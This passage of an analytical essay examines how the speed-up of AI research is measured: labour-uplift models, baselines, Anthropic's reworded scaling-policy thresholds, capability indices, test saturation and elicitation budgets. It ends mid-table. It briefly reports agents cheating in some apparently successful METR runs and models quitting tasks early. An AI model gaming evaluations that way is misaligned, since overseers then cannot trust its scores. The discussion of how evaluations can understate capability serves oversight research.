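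The next step goes from software to labour. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour and computing power for experiments count equally. The speed of software progress is then the square root of the labour uplift, so the required uplift is the square of the software speedup. Cotra uses a range of two to three for software, because it is uncertain how large the overall speedup is and how much of it comes from AI, and so arrives at four to nine times the labour. If labour has a weight α instead of one half, the required uplift is the software speedup raised to the power 1/α, and the answer changes a great deal:

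| Weight of labour (α) | Uplift needed for software 2.5 times as fast | Uplift needed for software 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

The table assumes that researchers have only as many chips for experiments as the old trend would have given them. In the equal-weights case, a developer that doubled this supply by moving chips from customers to research would need an uplift of 4.5 instead of 9.

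The Cobb-Douglas function also implies that enough labour can always make up for scarce chips. If labour and experiments are harder to substitute, with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, the formula takes the same form as Amdahl's law with p at one half. The pace of software progress could then never quite double, however productive the researchers became. A doubling caused mainly by AI would count against that model.

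An uplift large enough to reach a faster pace will not be large enough to sustain it. Each new compute multiplier takes more work to find than the last, and at the old pace developers made up for this by adding staff and computing power. A developer that moves three times as fast uses up the easier ideas three times as fast. If research effort had to double every year to hold the old pace, it would have to grow eightfold every year to hold the new one. Companies cannot hire that fast, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. That is why Cotra's guess for late 2026 is as high as ten, close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff report informally.

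In the same chain, a modest acceleration factor can correspond to a much larger gain in researcher productivity. With equal weights throughout, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up software by a factor of 1.41 and overall progress by only 1.2. Speeding up overall progress by 1.5 requires four times the labour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. If that forecast concerned overall capability, it implied researchers 1.7 to 2.6 times as productive. If it concerned researcher uplift, it implied that overall progress would be only 4 to 7 percent faster. Without knowing which definition was used, a reader cannot tell whether the forecast implied a large or small change in how research works.

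### Earlier years, or the same company without AI

An acceleration factor also depends on which earlier pace is used as the denominator. Progress is uneven, so a period's average pace differs from the pace of its fastest stretch. Suppose a developer released six generations of models at equal intervals and progressed at 8, 9, 14, 13, 12 and 10 index points a year. A current pace of 24 points a year would be 2.2 times the overall average (11), 1.8 times the average of the fastest three consecutive generations (13) and 1.7 times the pace of the fastest single generation (14).

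There is a good reason to use the fastest stretch: if progress had already run well above average for a year or two before AI contributed much, another such burst would be weak evidence that AI was responsible. But the fastest stretch is also the one most likely to be partly due to luck or a favourable set of tests, so it tends to overstate the pace the developer could have sustained. Anthropic reduces this problem by requiring the stretch to cover at least three model generations. However, the footnote that sets this requirement does not define a generation, so a developer that counts minor releases as generations could use a much shorter and faster stretch.

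A fixed period can't be moved later, but someone still has to estimate how fast progress was during it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used early 2018 to early 2024 and put the average gain at about 35-fold a year. Anthropic got this figure by multiplying 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for more efficient algorithms and 3 for improvements after the main training run, such as better prompting and tools. It took the 4.2 and the 2.8 from published research and called the 3 an informal estimate. Doubling the pace meant a gain of 35 squared, or roughly 1,000-fold, in a year. Without the informal estimate, the average would have been about 12-fold a year, and doubling the pace would have meant a gain of about 140-fold.

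These differences are large even on a logarithmic scale. In the example Anthropic now gives, the ordinary gain in a year is ninefold, so an 81-fold gain is an acceleration factor of exactly 2. The same gain is a factor of only 1.2 against the 35-fold average and 1.8 against the 12-fold average.

A developer can also compare its current pace with the pace it would have today without AI. This comes closer to measuring AI's contribution, but nobody can observe the pace without AI. The resulting speedup can be higher or lower than one measured against the past. Suppose the old pace was 10 points a year and the current pace is 18, a speedup of 1.8 over the past. If ideas have become harder to find and the company would now manage only 8 points without AI, the speedup is 2.25. If it has bought so many chips that it would now manage 12 without AI, the speedup is 1.5.

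The two comparisons differ much more in an example from Kwa, in which computing power grows eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5. On Greenblatt's weights, research would then run about 5.1 times as fast as before, leaving aside that ideas get harder to find. AI would account for only a factor of two, so a developer could report a twofold speedup. That is the right figure for a threshold meant to detect the effect of AI, but the wrong one for estimating how much time remains to prepare for more capable models.

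"Without AI" is ambiguous as well. A company that lost its AI tools overnight would do badly for a while, because its staff have organised their work around them. A company that had never had the tools would have hired more people and kept its old ways of working. The overnight comparison gives a lower pace without AI and therefore a higher acceleration factor.

Published estimates usually avoid these difficulties by using recent years as the baseline. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, and that its index estimate was 1.9. Coding assistants were already in use during the later part of that baseline. If they raised its average pace by just over 5 percent, progress since October 2025 would be twice as fast as progress without any AI. Anthropic's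 policy excludes from the baseline only periods when AI contributed significantly, and Anthropic decides whether 5 percent is "significant".

### How Anthropic reworded its threshold

Anthropic has changed both the quantity and the baseline in its threshold since it first adopted one for AI research.

| Version | In force from | Key wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
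| 2.2 | May 2025 | One year's gain equal to "two years of the average rate of progress" in 2018–2024 |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | A model could fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace "into a single year" |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Double "the rate we'd expect in the absence of significant AI contributions" |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Double that rate and also "the fastest rate of extended progress" |

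In 2024, Anthropic had one threshold for AI research, which a model could reach either by causing this acceleration or by doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Reaching it triggered at least the ASL-3 security standard, one level above the ASL-2 standard that the company's models had to meet at the time, and Anthropic expected to need more, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". In March 2025 it split the threshold in two. Automating the entry-level job required the ASL-3 standard, and only dramatic acceleration required at least ASL-4, which was meant to stop states from stealing a model. Version 2.2 kept both thresholds and measured acceleration by the effective compute of the world's most capable model, so a developer merely catching up with its rivals would not have reached the acceleration threshold.

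Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept the years 2018–2024 but referred to what "a model could" do, where the old text had referred to what Anthropic "observed or projected". It also changed the consequences by moving security against the strongest attackers from the company's own requirements to its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

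Five weeks later Anthropic changed the wording again, after readers pointed out that compressing two years of progress into one could mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic said it meant capabilities. In Cotra's simple model, doubling researchers' productivity raises the overall pace of progress by about a fifth, and doubling the overall pace takes about nine times the labour. If Anthropic had meant productivity, Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 for the second quarter of 2026 would have put the company past the threshold by the summer.

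On its website, Anthropic listed this change among minor updates that did not "significantly change the substance of the policy". In the policy's own list of changes, it wrote that the revision "involves some substantive changes" to better reflect its intent, though it did not regard them as significant. Besides choosing between the two readings, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced the fixed years with an estimate of progress without AI, required that automation plausibly cause a substantial part of the doubling, and added a separate route to the threshold for models that could replace the whole research staff.

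Dropping the fixed years may have made the threshold easier to reach. If yearly progress without AI would now be close to the ninefold gain in Anthropic's example, doubling the pace would require an 81-fold gain in a year, far less than the 1,000-fold gain that the old average implied. Anthropic presents the ninefold figure only as an illustration, so it is hard to know whether the threshold fell in practice.

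The July revision, by contrast, could only raise the threshold or leave it where it was. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) added the second baseline and required that a continued trend "seems likely to lead" to greater acceleration, not just that it "could lead" there, as before. Anthropic mainly wanted to exclude steady or slowing progress, because if AI is only keeping the pace from falling, the pace may well stay the same. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

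That explanation justifies comparing the pace with past progress, but it does not require using the fastest stretch as the baseline. A rule that the pace must be clearly rising would also have excluded steady progress. In the example of the six model generations, a pace of 24 points a year would be more than double the expected rate of 11 but less than double the rate of the best three generations, even though progress had plainly sped up.

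Critics object to a developer changing a threshold as it comes near because by then the developer can tell which wording will suit it, which it could not have done years ahead. By July 2026 Anthropic had months of internal data on its own pace and could work out roughly where each wording would set the threshold. The new text took effect on July 8, a week before the date by which METR thinks Anthropic's models may already have crossed the threshold. This matters even if the company did not intend to postpone anything. If staff notice the ambiguities that would trigger a threshold too early and overlook those that would trigger it too late, a series of honest corrections will still raise the threshold.

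Anthropic can reasonably argue that nobody could have written a precise definition in 2024, when effective compute was itself a provisional idea, and that a threshold triggered for the wrong reason would waste the precautions attached to it. The company published its changes with explanations, and Cotra notes that even under the stricter wording it told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The objection is stronger against the procedure than against any single edit. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect, so outsiders have no guaranteed chance to object beforehand.

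A threshold can also miss acceleration if it is designed to detect the full automation of research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A developer that watches mainly for AI that can replace its researchers may conclude that the danger is distant while those researchers are already working several times as fast.

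Companies that change an accounting method generally have to restate earlier results under the new one, so that investors can distinguish a change in the business from a change in the method. A developer could do something similar by reporting its acceleration under both the old and new definitions for a year after each revision. If Anthropic had done this in August 2026, readers could have seen whether its figure was below two under the April definition as well.

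## Choice of tasks, models and dates in a capability index

A developer that reported its pace under both an old and a new definition would still have to measure it, and no single test can measure it for long. Models usually fail a hard test almost completely, then improve quickly, and then answer nearly everything correctly. A capability index avoids this by combining tests of different difficulty, but whoever builds it has to choose the tests, models and dates. When METR varied its method in a study of Anthropic, the acceleration factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

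### From test scores to a rate of progress

Epoch AI's index relies on item response theory, which comes from educational testing and lets examiners compare students who took different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the group uses a large set of results to estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty for each test. In its standard form, the theory links the two to the model's chance of success:

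p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here p is the share of a test's questions that the model answers correctly, C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half the questions right. For a test with a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.2, the formula gives these scores:

| Capability (C) | Expected score (p) |
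|---|---|
| 140 | 11.9% |
| 150 | 50.0% |
| 160 | 88.1% |
| 170 | 98.2% |
| 180 | 99.8% |

Analysts can't observe C, D or α directly, so they look for the values that best reproduce all the scores at once. Results from models run on both an old test and a new one put the two tests on the same scale, so analysts can place a model on it without running that model on every test. The units are arbitrary. According to Epoch AI, only relative changes in the slope show that progress is getting faster or slower, and a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

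Anthropic (2026) described its own version, AECI, in the system card (safety documentation) for Claude Mythos Preview in April. According to a set of notes titled *Epoch AI*, AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of tests, mostly Anthropic's own. AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's because few results connect the internal tests to the public ones.

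To get an acceleration factor, an analyst plots the scores of successive models against time, fits one straight line before a chosen date and another after it, and divides the second slope by the first.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic in this way between August 12 and October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's staff did the work of two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees, and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR also lists Anthropic's own analyses of its speedup and its forecasts for a future model. But METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

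METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects the uncertainty under one method, while changing the method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Both ranges include 2, so METR could not establish from the index whether Anthropic's pace had doubled. METR concluded overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised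 by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

The difference between a factor of 1.9 and a factor of 2 is very small in index points. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent trend on METR's graph at about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier pace, the earlier pace was about 15.3 points a year, and doubling it would mean 30.5 points a year, 1.5 more than the recent trend.

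### Which tests to include

Developers have far more tests than they need for an index. Anthropic gave METR (2026) scores on 212 tests for its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 alone. Many probably measure similar skills, so a suite can contain a lot of coding tests and few tests of judgement without anyone planning it.

The mix of tasks in an index affects the measured acceleration if AI improves faster at some kinds of work than at others. Suppose a developer's models used to gain 15 points a year on everything, and now gain 36 on coding and 22 on judgement. If the index works roughly like an average, a suite with equal numbers of coding and judgement tests gives 29 points a year, or 1.9 times the old rate. With the same models, the factor is 1.7 if three quarters of the tests are about judgement and 2.2, more than a doubling, if three quarters are about coding.

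There is some evidence that models are improving faster on tasks with definite answers than on open-ended research. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Tests with definite answers are much easier to write than tests of these research choices, so most suites probably contain too many of the tasks on which models improve fastest. That would make an index overstate progress in overall research ability. A developer would have good reason to correct the imbalance, and doing so would also lower the figure it reports.

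Anthropic's threshold refers to "aggregate capabilities" and does not specify a mix of tests. The company could therefore drop coding tests because they are repetitive, or add them because they are closest to its researchers' work.

### How hard the hardest tests are

Analysts must also make an assumption about how test difficulties are spread. Epoch uses Bayesian statistics, in which an analyst begins with a rough expectation, such as a bell curve, and adjusts it as results come in. The starting expectation makes little difference when there are plenty of results. It matters most for a new and very hard test that only a few models have taken.

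Suppose the results alone put such a test at a difficulty of 170, with a standard error of 10. If the analyst expects difficulties to average 140 with a standard deviation of 10, the expectation and the results get equal weight and the estimate is 155. If the expected standard deviation is 20, the results get more weight and the estimate is 164. A model that answers half the questions would then have a capability of about 155 or 164, if other tests provide little information about it. At 15 points a year, the nine-point gap equals about seven months of progress.

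The newest models' scores depend most on the newest tests, so an assumption that pulls the estimated difficulty of hard tests toward the average also lowers the end of the trend line and the acceleration factor. Few readers of a risk report would notice this assumption, and a developer could defend either including or omitting it on technical grounds.

### Frontier models and the case of Opus 4.7

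After scoring models, a developer has to choose which ones to fit the trend line to. Anthropic's usual rule is to count only models that scored higher than all its earlier ones. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, it reported that a line fitted to eight such models, ending with Opus 4.6, rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7, which came out later and belongs to a smaller family of models, was only 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error. Anthropic left Opus 4.7 out of the calculation because it scored lower than Mythos Preview.

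Progress in the spring of 2026 looks very different depending on which of the two models is used. Suppose Opus 4.6 was exactly on the old trend line and both successors came two months later. The old trend would have added 2.3 points in that time. Mythos Preview would have gained 8.1 points, about 3.6 times the old pace, and Opus 4.7 would have gained 3.3, about 1.4 times the old pace. Two months is far too short for a reliable rate, but a report published every few months may have little more new data than that.

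Anthropic's rule is suitable for measuring what the company can build. It is less suitable for detecting faster research, because a developer can also get a better model by training a bigger one. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large. On that view, Opus 4.7 was the fairer comparison, and it showed little acceleration. However, METR later said it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration it measured. If Mythos Preview was on the usual compute trend, Anthropic may have spent less than usual on Opus 4.7, as dprkay suggests.

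When dprkay left Mythos models out of METR's data, later Opus models brought the recent trend to 34.8 points a year, steeper than the trend for the Mythos models themselves. This is probably because Anthropic could train the smaller models on the output of the larger ones. Counting only Opus models would therefore have given a low figure in the spring and a figure above METR's in the autumn. The rule has no consistent bias, but a developer free to pick a rule for each report could have chosen the lower figure both times.

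### Models that only the developer uses

AI companies keep some models for their own staff, and these are the most likely to be speeding up research. According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone were compatible with a single step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The scores of internal models ruled that out. An earlier Anthropic estimate was about 1.7, and adding recent internal models raised it to about 1.9.

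The public knew of one of those models, which Anthropic calls Model 2, only from the August risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not intend to release it. Anthropic described Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but not by as much as Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) compares Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 on AECI, which was only about 1.5 points, with its result on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. On that test, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 and 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview.

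These results conflict less than they seem to, because small differences in capability produce large differences in score near the middle of the curve. If the substitution test had an α of 0.2, as in the table above, the gap between 50.3 and 62.8 percent would equal 2.6 index points. At the recent pace, that is about a month of progress, compared with about three weeks for 1.5 points. With an α of 0.1, the gap would equal 5.1 points, or two months. The substitution test also put Mythos 5 below the older Mythos Preview, although METR found Mythos 5 generally better than an early version of that model on hard software tasks. Either the test is noisy or it measures something that Anthropic's general training does not reliably improve.

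Mowshowitz suspects that the index underrates Model 2 because Anthropic built it for internal work and did not give it the usual range of skills. If so, an index that covers everything from chemistry to translation would capture only a small part of an improvement that mattered a great deal to the company's research. A developer that trained its best internal models narrowly for research could speed up its work considerably while its index rose at the ordinary rate. Its reported factor would be accurate for aggregate capabilities, but people relying on it would learn late that research had sped up.

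### One company or the whole industry

When METR included models from every developer, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If Anthropic's models scored below their true ability shortly before October 2025, their later rise looks steeper than it was, and 1.9 is too high. If competitors' scores owe more to tuning, adding their models makes the trend a worse guide to real ability, and the 1.4 is little reason to doubt the 1.9.

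The timing of earlier advances offers another explanation. In a late 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's scores made a similar change only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the two doublings do not mean that the industry became four times as fast. Todd had also suggested in the spring that Anthropic might only be catching up after lagging on the index.

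This would account for much of the gap. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and OpenAI's faster pace is already included in the industry's results for most of that period, but not in Anthropic's. If the industry is now also gaining 29 points a year, a factor of 1.4 implies that it was gaining about 21 points a year earlier, compared with 15 for Anthropic alone.

Anthropic's current threshold concerns the company's own progress, so 1.9 is the relevant figure. Under version 2.2 of its policy, which measured progress by the world's most capable model, 1.4 would have been closer to the relevant figure. Even if the catch-up explanation is correct, AI could still have contributed to Anthropic's acceleration, most of which METR tentatively credits to AI.

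### When a model counts

A developer can date a model by the day its staff began using it or by its release date. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, when the model was still in testing, and published them 47 days later, on November 9. At a rate of 29 points a year, Anthropic's models would gain 3.7 points in that time, more than twice Model 2's lead over Mythos 5.

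A constant delay between internal use and release shifts the whole line sideways, so the slope changes only if the delay gets longer or shorter. Suppose a developer released its models immediately in 2025, and its release dates show a gain of 29 points over the following year. If the last model had been in internal use for 47 days before its release, the developer made that gain in 318 days, a rate of 33 points a year. Compared with an earlier pace of 15.3 points a year, the acceleration factor rises from 1.9 to 2.2.

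Release delays may well grow as models become more dangerous and companies spend longer on safety tests, so using release dates would make research look slower as these precautions increased. Internal dates avoid this problem, but the developer has to decide when use began, since a model usually exists in several unfinished versions. METR's graph gives Model 2 and an early version of Mythos 5.2 the same dates as public models, which dprkay takes as a sign that each pair came from the same initial training run. Small gaps between such versions can reflect a few weeks of extra training and are poor evidence of the long-term pace.

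### Where the trend changes

An analyst who compares two straight lines has to decide where the first ends. METR's comparison starts the faster period in October 2025, which assumes that progress has been faster ever since, but the same scores could include a sudden jump when Mythos Preview appeared.

A one-time jump raises the index's annual gain for only one year. A jump of 6 points added to an ordinary year's gain of 15 makes 21, or 1.4 times the old pace, but the next year's gain is 15 again if nothing else changes. A lasting increase in the slope would produce the larger gain every year, so it would be a much stronger sign of runaway improvement.

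dprkay redrew METR's graph with various lines, using an AI model to do the work. With a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a new slope, the slope came to 1.63 times the old one. When the new slope started ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to allow researchers time to make use of it, the figure was 1.69. Both are below METR's 1.9, though dprkay still thinks the pace had probably doubled by the autumn and had been nearer 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026. An average over the whole year would then understate the current pace.

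An analyst who searches for the date with the sharpest bend will tend to find one even in random noise, and the resulting factor will be too high. Fixing the date in advance prevents this, but a date set too early mixes ordinary progress into the faster period and lowers the factor. The small number of models makes both problems worse. Anthropic published the scores as a chart, which makes it harder for outsiders to try other lines. For *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, an analysis of two of the models, a statistical consultant first had to read the values off the image.

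### Tests that have become too easy

A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer detect improvement. In the table above, a model that moves from a capability of 150 to 160 gains 38 percentage points, but a model that moves from 170 to 180 gains less than two. On a test of 100 questions, that is one or two more correct answers, which could easily be luck. When a model scores 50 percent on such a test, the standard error of its estimated capability is about 1 index point. At 98 percent, it is about 3.6 points, too large to detect a lead like Model 2's.

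Mistakes in the test can turn this loss of precision into a downward bias. Suppose 2 percent of the questions have a wrong answer in the key, so a perfect model would score 98 percent. Models with true capabilities of 165 and 175 would score 93.4 and 97.3 percent. The formula converts those scores to capabilities of 163.2 and 168.0, so a true gain of ten points appears as a gain of less than five. If the whole recent trend were based on tests like this one, a developer whose pace had doubled would see almost no change in its measured pace. Analysts can let the curve level off below 100 percent, but then the result depends on where they set the ceiling.

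An index remains useful when some of its tests are saturated, as long as it also contains harder ones, and this is one of its main advantages over a single benchmark. But harder tests are running short. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer register gains, and METR warned that saturation was increasing among the tests behind its own estimate. In June, METR had run Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged the model to be roughly on trend partly because of additional information from Anthropic. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

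A high score shows that a model is above a certain level but not how far above. Once every new model scores 98 percent, the results are equally consistent with slow progress, steady progress and a tripling of the pace. After Anthropic reported that all its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation, Hjalmar Wijk replied in November 2025, in comments that the LessWrong user wunan quoted, that such results did very little to rule out an imminent acceleration. The date on which a test saturates can still be informative. If the old trend pointed to saturation in March 2027 and models reached it in September 2026, progress up to that level was faster than expected, though the test cannot measure any later progress.

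Saturation is a particular problem for Anthropic's threshold, because since July a steady or slowing pace has meant that the threshold is not met. An index of saturated tests will level off even if research is speeding up, and staff who mistook this for a real slowdown could conclude in good faith that the company had not met the threshold. Replacing the tests solves the problem only if the developer also runs enough of its older models on the new tests. Without those results, the estimated size of the recent gain depends heavily on how difficult the analysts assumed the new tests to be.

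## How hard evaluators try to get a model to perform

The harder tests that replace saturated ones can take a model hours of work, and its score depends on how long the evaluators let it run. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills, progress over a year looked about 60 percent faster with a budget twenty times as large. A developer can therefore report a slower pace by testing with a smaller budget. But extra effort by evaluators does not always raise a score, and some popular ways of helping a model make almost no difference.

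### Why a score is usually a lower bound

A model that fails a task may be unable to do it, or it may have lacked a tool, misread the instructions or run out of budget. Evaluators usually set the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that if the score is still rising when the tokens run out, it is a lower bound on what the model can do.

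This holds only if the successes are real. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that the agent had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks. Luck can also raise a score. When METR (2026) asked agents to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but repeat measurements showed no gain over the program they had started with.

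### What elicitation involves and what it costs

| Part of elicitation | What evaluators do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Reword the instructions and tell the model its budget | Staff hours |
| Tools and scaffolding | Write software that lets the model run code, keep notes or call on copies of itself | Engineering time, again with each new kind of model |
| Number of attempts | Repeat the task, or let the model correct its answer | Computing power, roughly in proportion to the attempts |
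| Token budget | Let each attempt run longer | Computing power, most of all on long tasks |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on similar tasks | Training runs, example data and specialists |
| Skilled staff time | Read failed runs and fix what went wrong | Researchers who could be building the next model |

Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that most improvements of this kind raised scores as much as training with over five times the computing power would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. But models then could do little work on their own, and long tasks have since made the token budget much more expensive. Across 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions,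 and a week's work takes billions.

### Measured effects on software and research tasks

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) provide the most systematic evidence in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, the same simple scaffold and ran each task ten times. In half of the runs, they told the model whether each answer was correct. Two of the benchmarks cover software: TerminalBench, where models work through a command line, and SWE-Bench Pro, where they change real programs.

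| Change in the test | TerminalBench | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the budget from the top of the usual range (7.3 to 10 million tokens; 16 to 30 million) | +1.3 points | +0.3 points |
| Letting the model submit further answers | +10.4 points | +14.4 points |
| Splitting the full budget among ten separate attempts | +6.3 points | +2.8 points |

This comparison starts from a generous token budget, which is the only reason the budget seems unimportant. According to AISI, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these software tasks by about 25 percent. Published SWE-Bench Pro evaluations have used from about 473,000 to 16 million tokens, so an evaluator could follow common practice and still miss much of what a model can do.

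Letting the model submit more answers raised its score even when it was not told whether earlier answers were correct. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gain was 12.7 points without this feedback and 16.0 points with it. Part of such a gain can come from the scoring method, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any answer was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro.

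The token budget matters more in AISI's hacking tests. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

Better scaffolds have a less consistent effect. METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. When METR repeatedly resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7 percent of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5 percent. Quadrupling the budget for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, to 32 million tokens, barely changed its time horizon. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, notes that a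 deliberately minimal scaffold solves about 74 percent of SWE-bench Verified, an older software benchmark, and tentatively suggests that added complexity brings diminishing gains. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that some specialist scaffolds perform much better than general ones, while others have no advantage.

The choice of scaffold had a large effect on one of Anthropic's AI research tests, which asks a model to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic on a chip. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported a best speedup of 190 times with its standard scaffold and 427 times with an experimental one. Anthropic estimated that a person would need about 8 hours to reach 200 times and about 40 hours to reach 300. The same model therefore matched just under a working day of human effort with the standard scaffold and more than a working week with the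 experimental one. Both speedups exceeded Anthropic's cut-off of 100 times, so the choice of scaffold did not change the formal result.

joelbkr reports in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that METR's staff expected early models to stop improving on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, but scores kept rising as METR added attempts. But a larger budget does not help if the model stops early. On PostTrainBench, where agents have ten hours to improve a language model, several models quit after two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tend to score higher.

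Money helps less when the hard part is choosing what to try. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), neither agent used all its computing power, and expert reviewers mainly criticised the choice of experiments and poor judgement about data. Even so, two-thirds of respondents thought the scaffold's limits might explain a failed run.

METR found a similar limit on NanoGPT after spending over $10,000. It estimated that human researchers would achieve more than the agent for the same money once the budget passed a crossover point, which ranged from $0 to $3,000 depending on the model. METR admits that its scaffold was probably inefficient, since experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. But it does not expect cheaper experiments to change the crossover point dramatically or to raise the best speedup the agents reached.

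### How elicitation changes the measured pace

If weak elicitation lowers every model's score by the same amount, the slope of the trend and the acceleration factor don't change. If the shortfall grows over time, the measured factor falls. Suppose a developer's models really gained 29 index points in a year, up from an earlier rate of 15.3 a year, which is an acceleration factor of 1.9. If its tests missed 1 point of ability at the start of the year and 6 at the end, the developer would measure a gain of 24 points and report a factor of about 1.6.

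There is good evidence that the shortfall can grow in this way. Newer models make better use of large budgets, so AISI's trend for the past year was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If every test in an index behaved like this, and the small budget had not affected the earlier period, a true factor of 2 would appear as 1.25. This is an extreme case, because an index contains many kinds of test, and the software benchmarks gained little from further increases once their budgets were large.

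Developers can also overstate progress. A developer that gives its newest model a better scaffold, but keeps the scores its older models earned with a worse one, will count improvements in its testing as progress in AI. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations under the same protocol and across a wide range of budgets. That requires retesting old models, which a developer in a hurry has little reason to do.

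### One cut-off, several correct results

Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on 45 software problems that it expected to take an engineer more than an hour each. To pass, the model had to solve more than half of them on average over ten trials. It averaged 21.24, just below the threshold of 22.5. In the document that reports this result, Anthropic scored hacking challenges by whether the model succeeded in at least one of 30 attempts.

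The second kind of scoring could have reversed the software result. Suppose the model always solves 18 of the problems, solves each of another 9 in 36 percent of attempts, and never solves the remaining 18. Its average is 18 + 9 × 0.36 = 21.24, the same as in Anthropic's test. If a problem counts as solved when either of two attempts succeeds, the expected total is 18 + 9 × (1 − 0.64²) = 23.3, and the model passes.

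Now suppose that a smaller token budget puts four of those 9 problems out of reach, while a larger one brings four more up to a 36 percent chance. The expected totals are:

| Token budget | Average of single attempts | Best of 2 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
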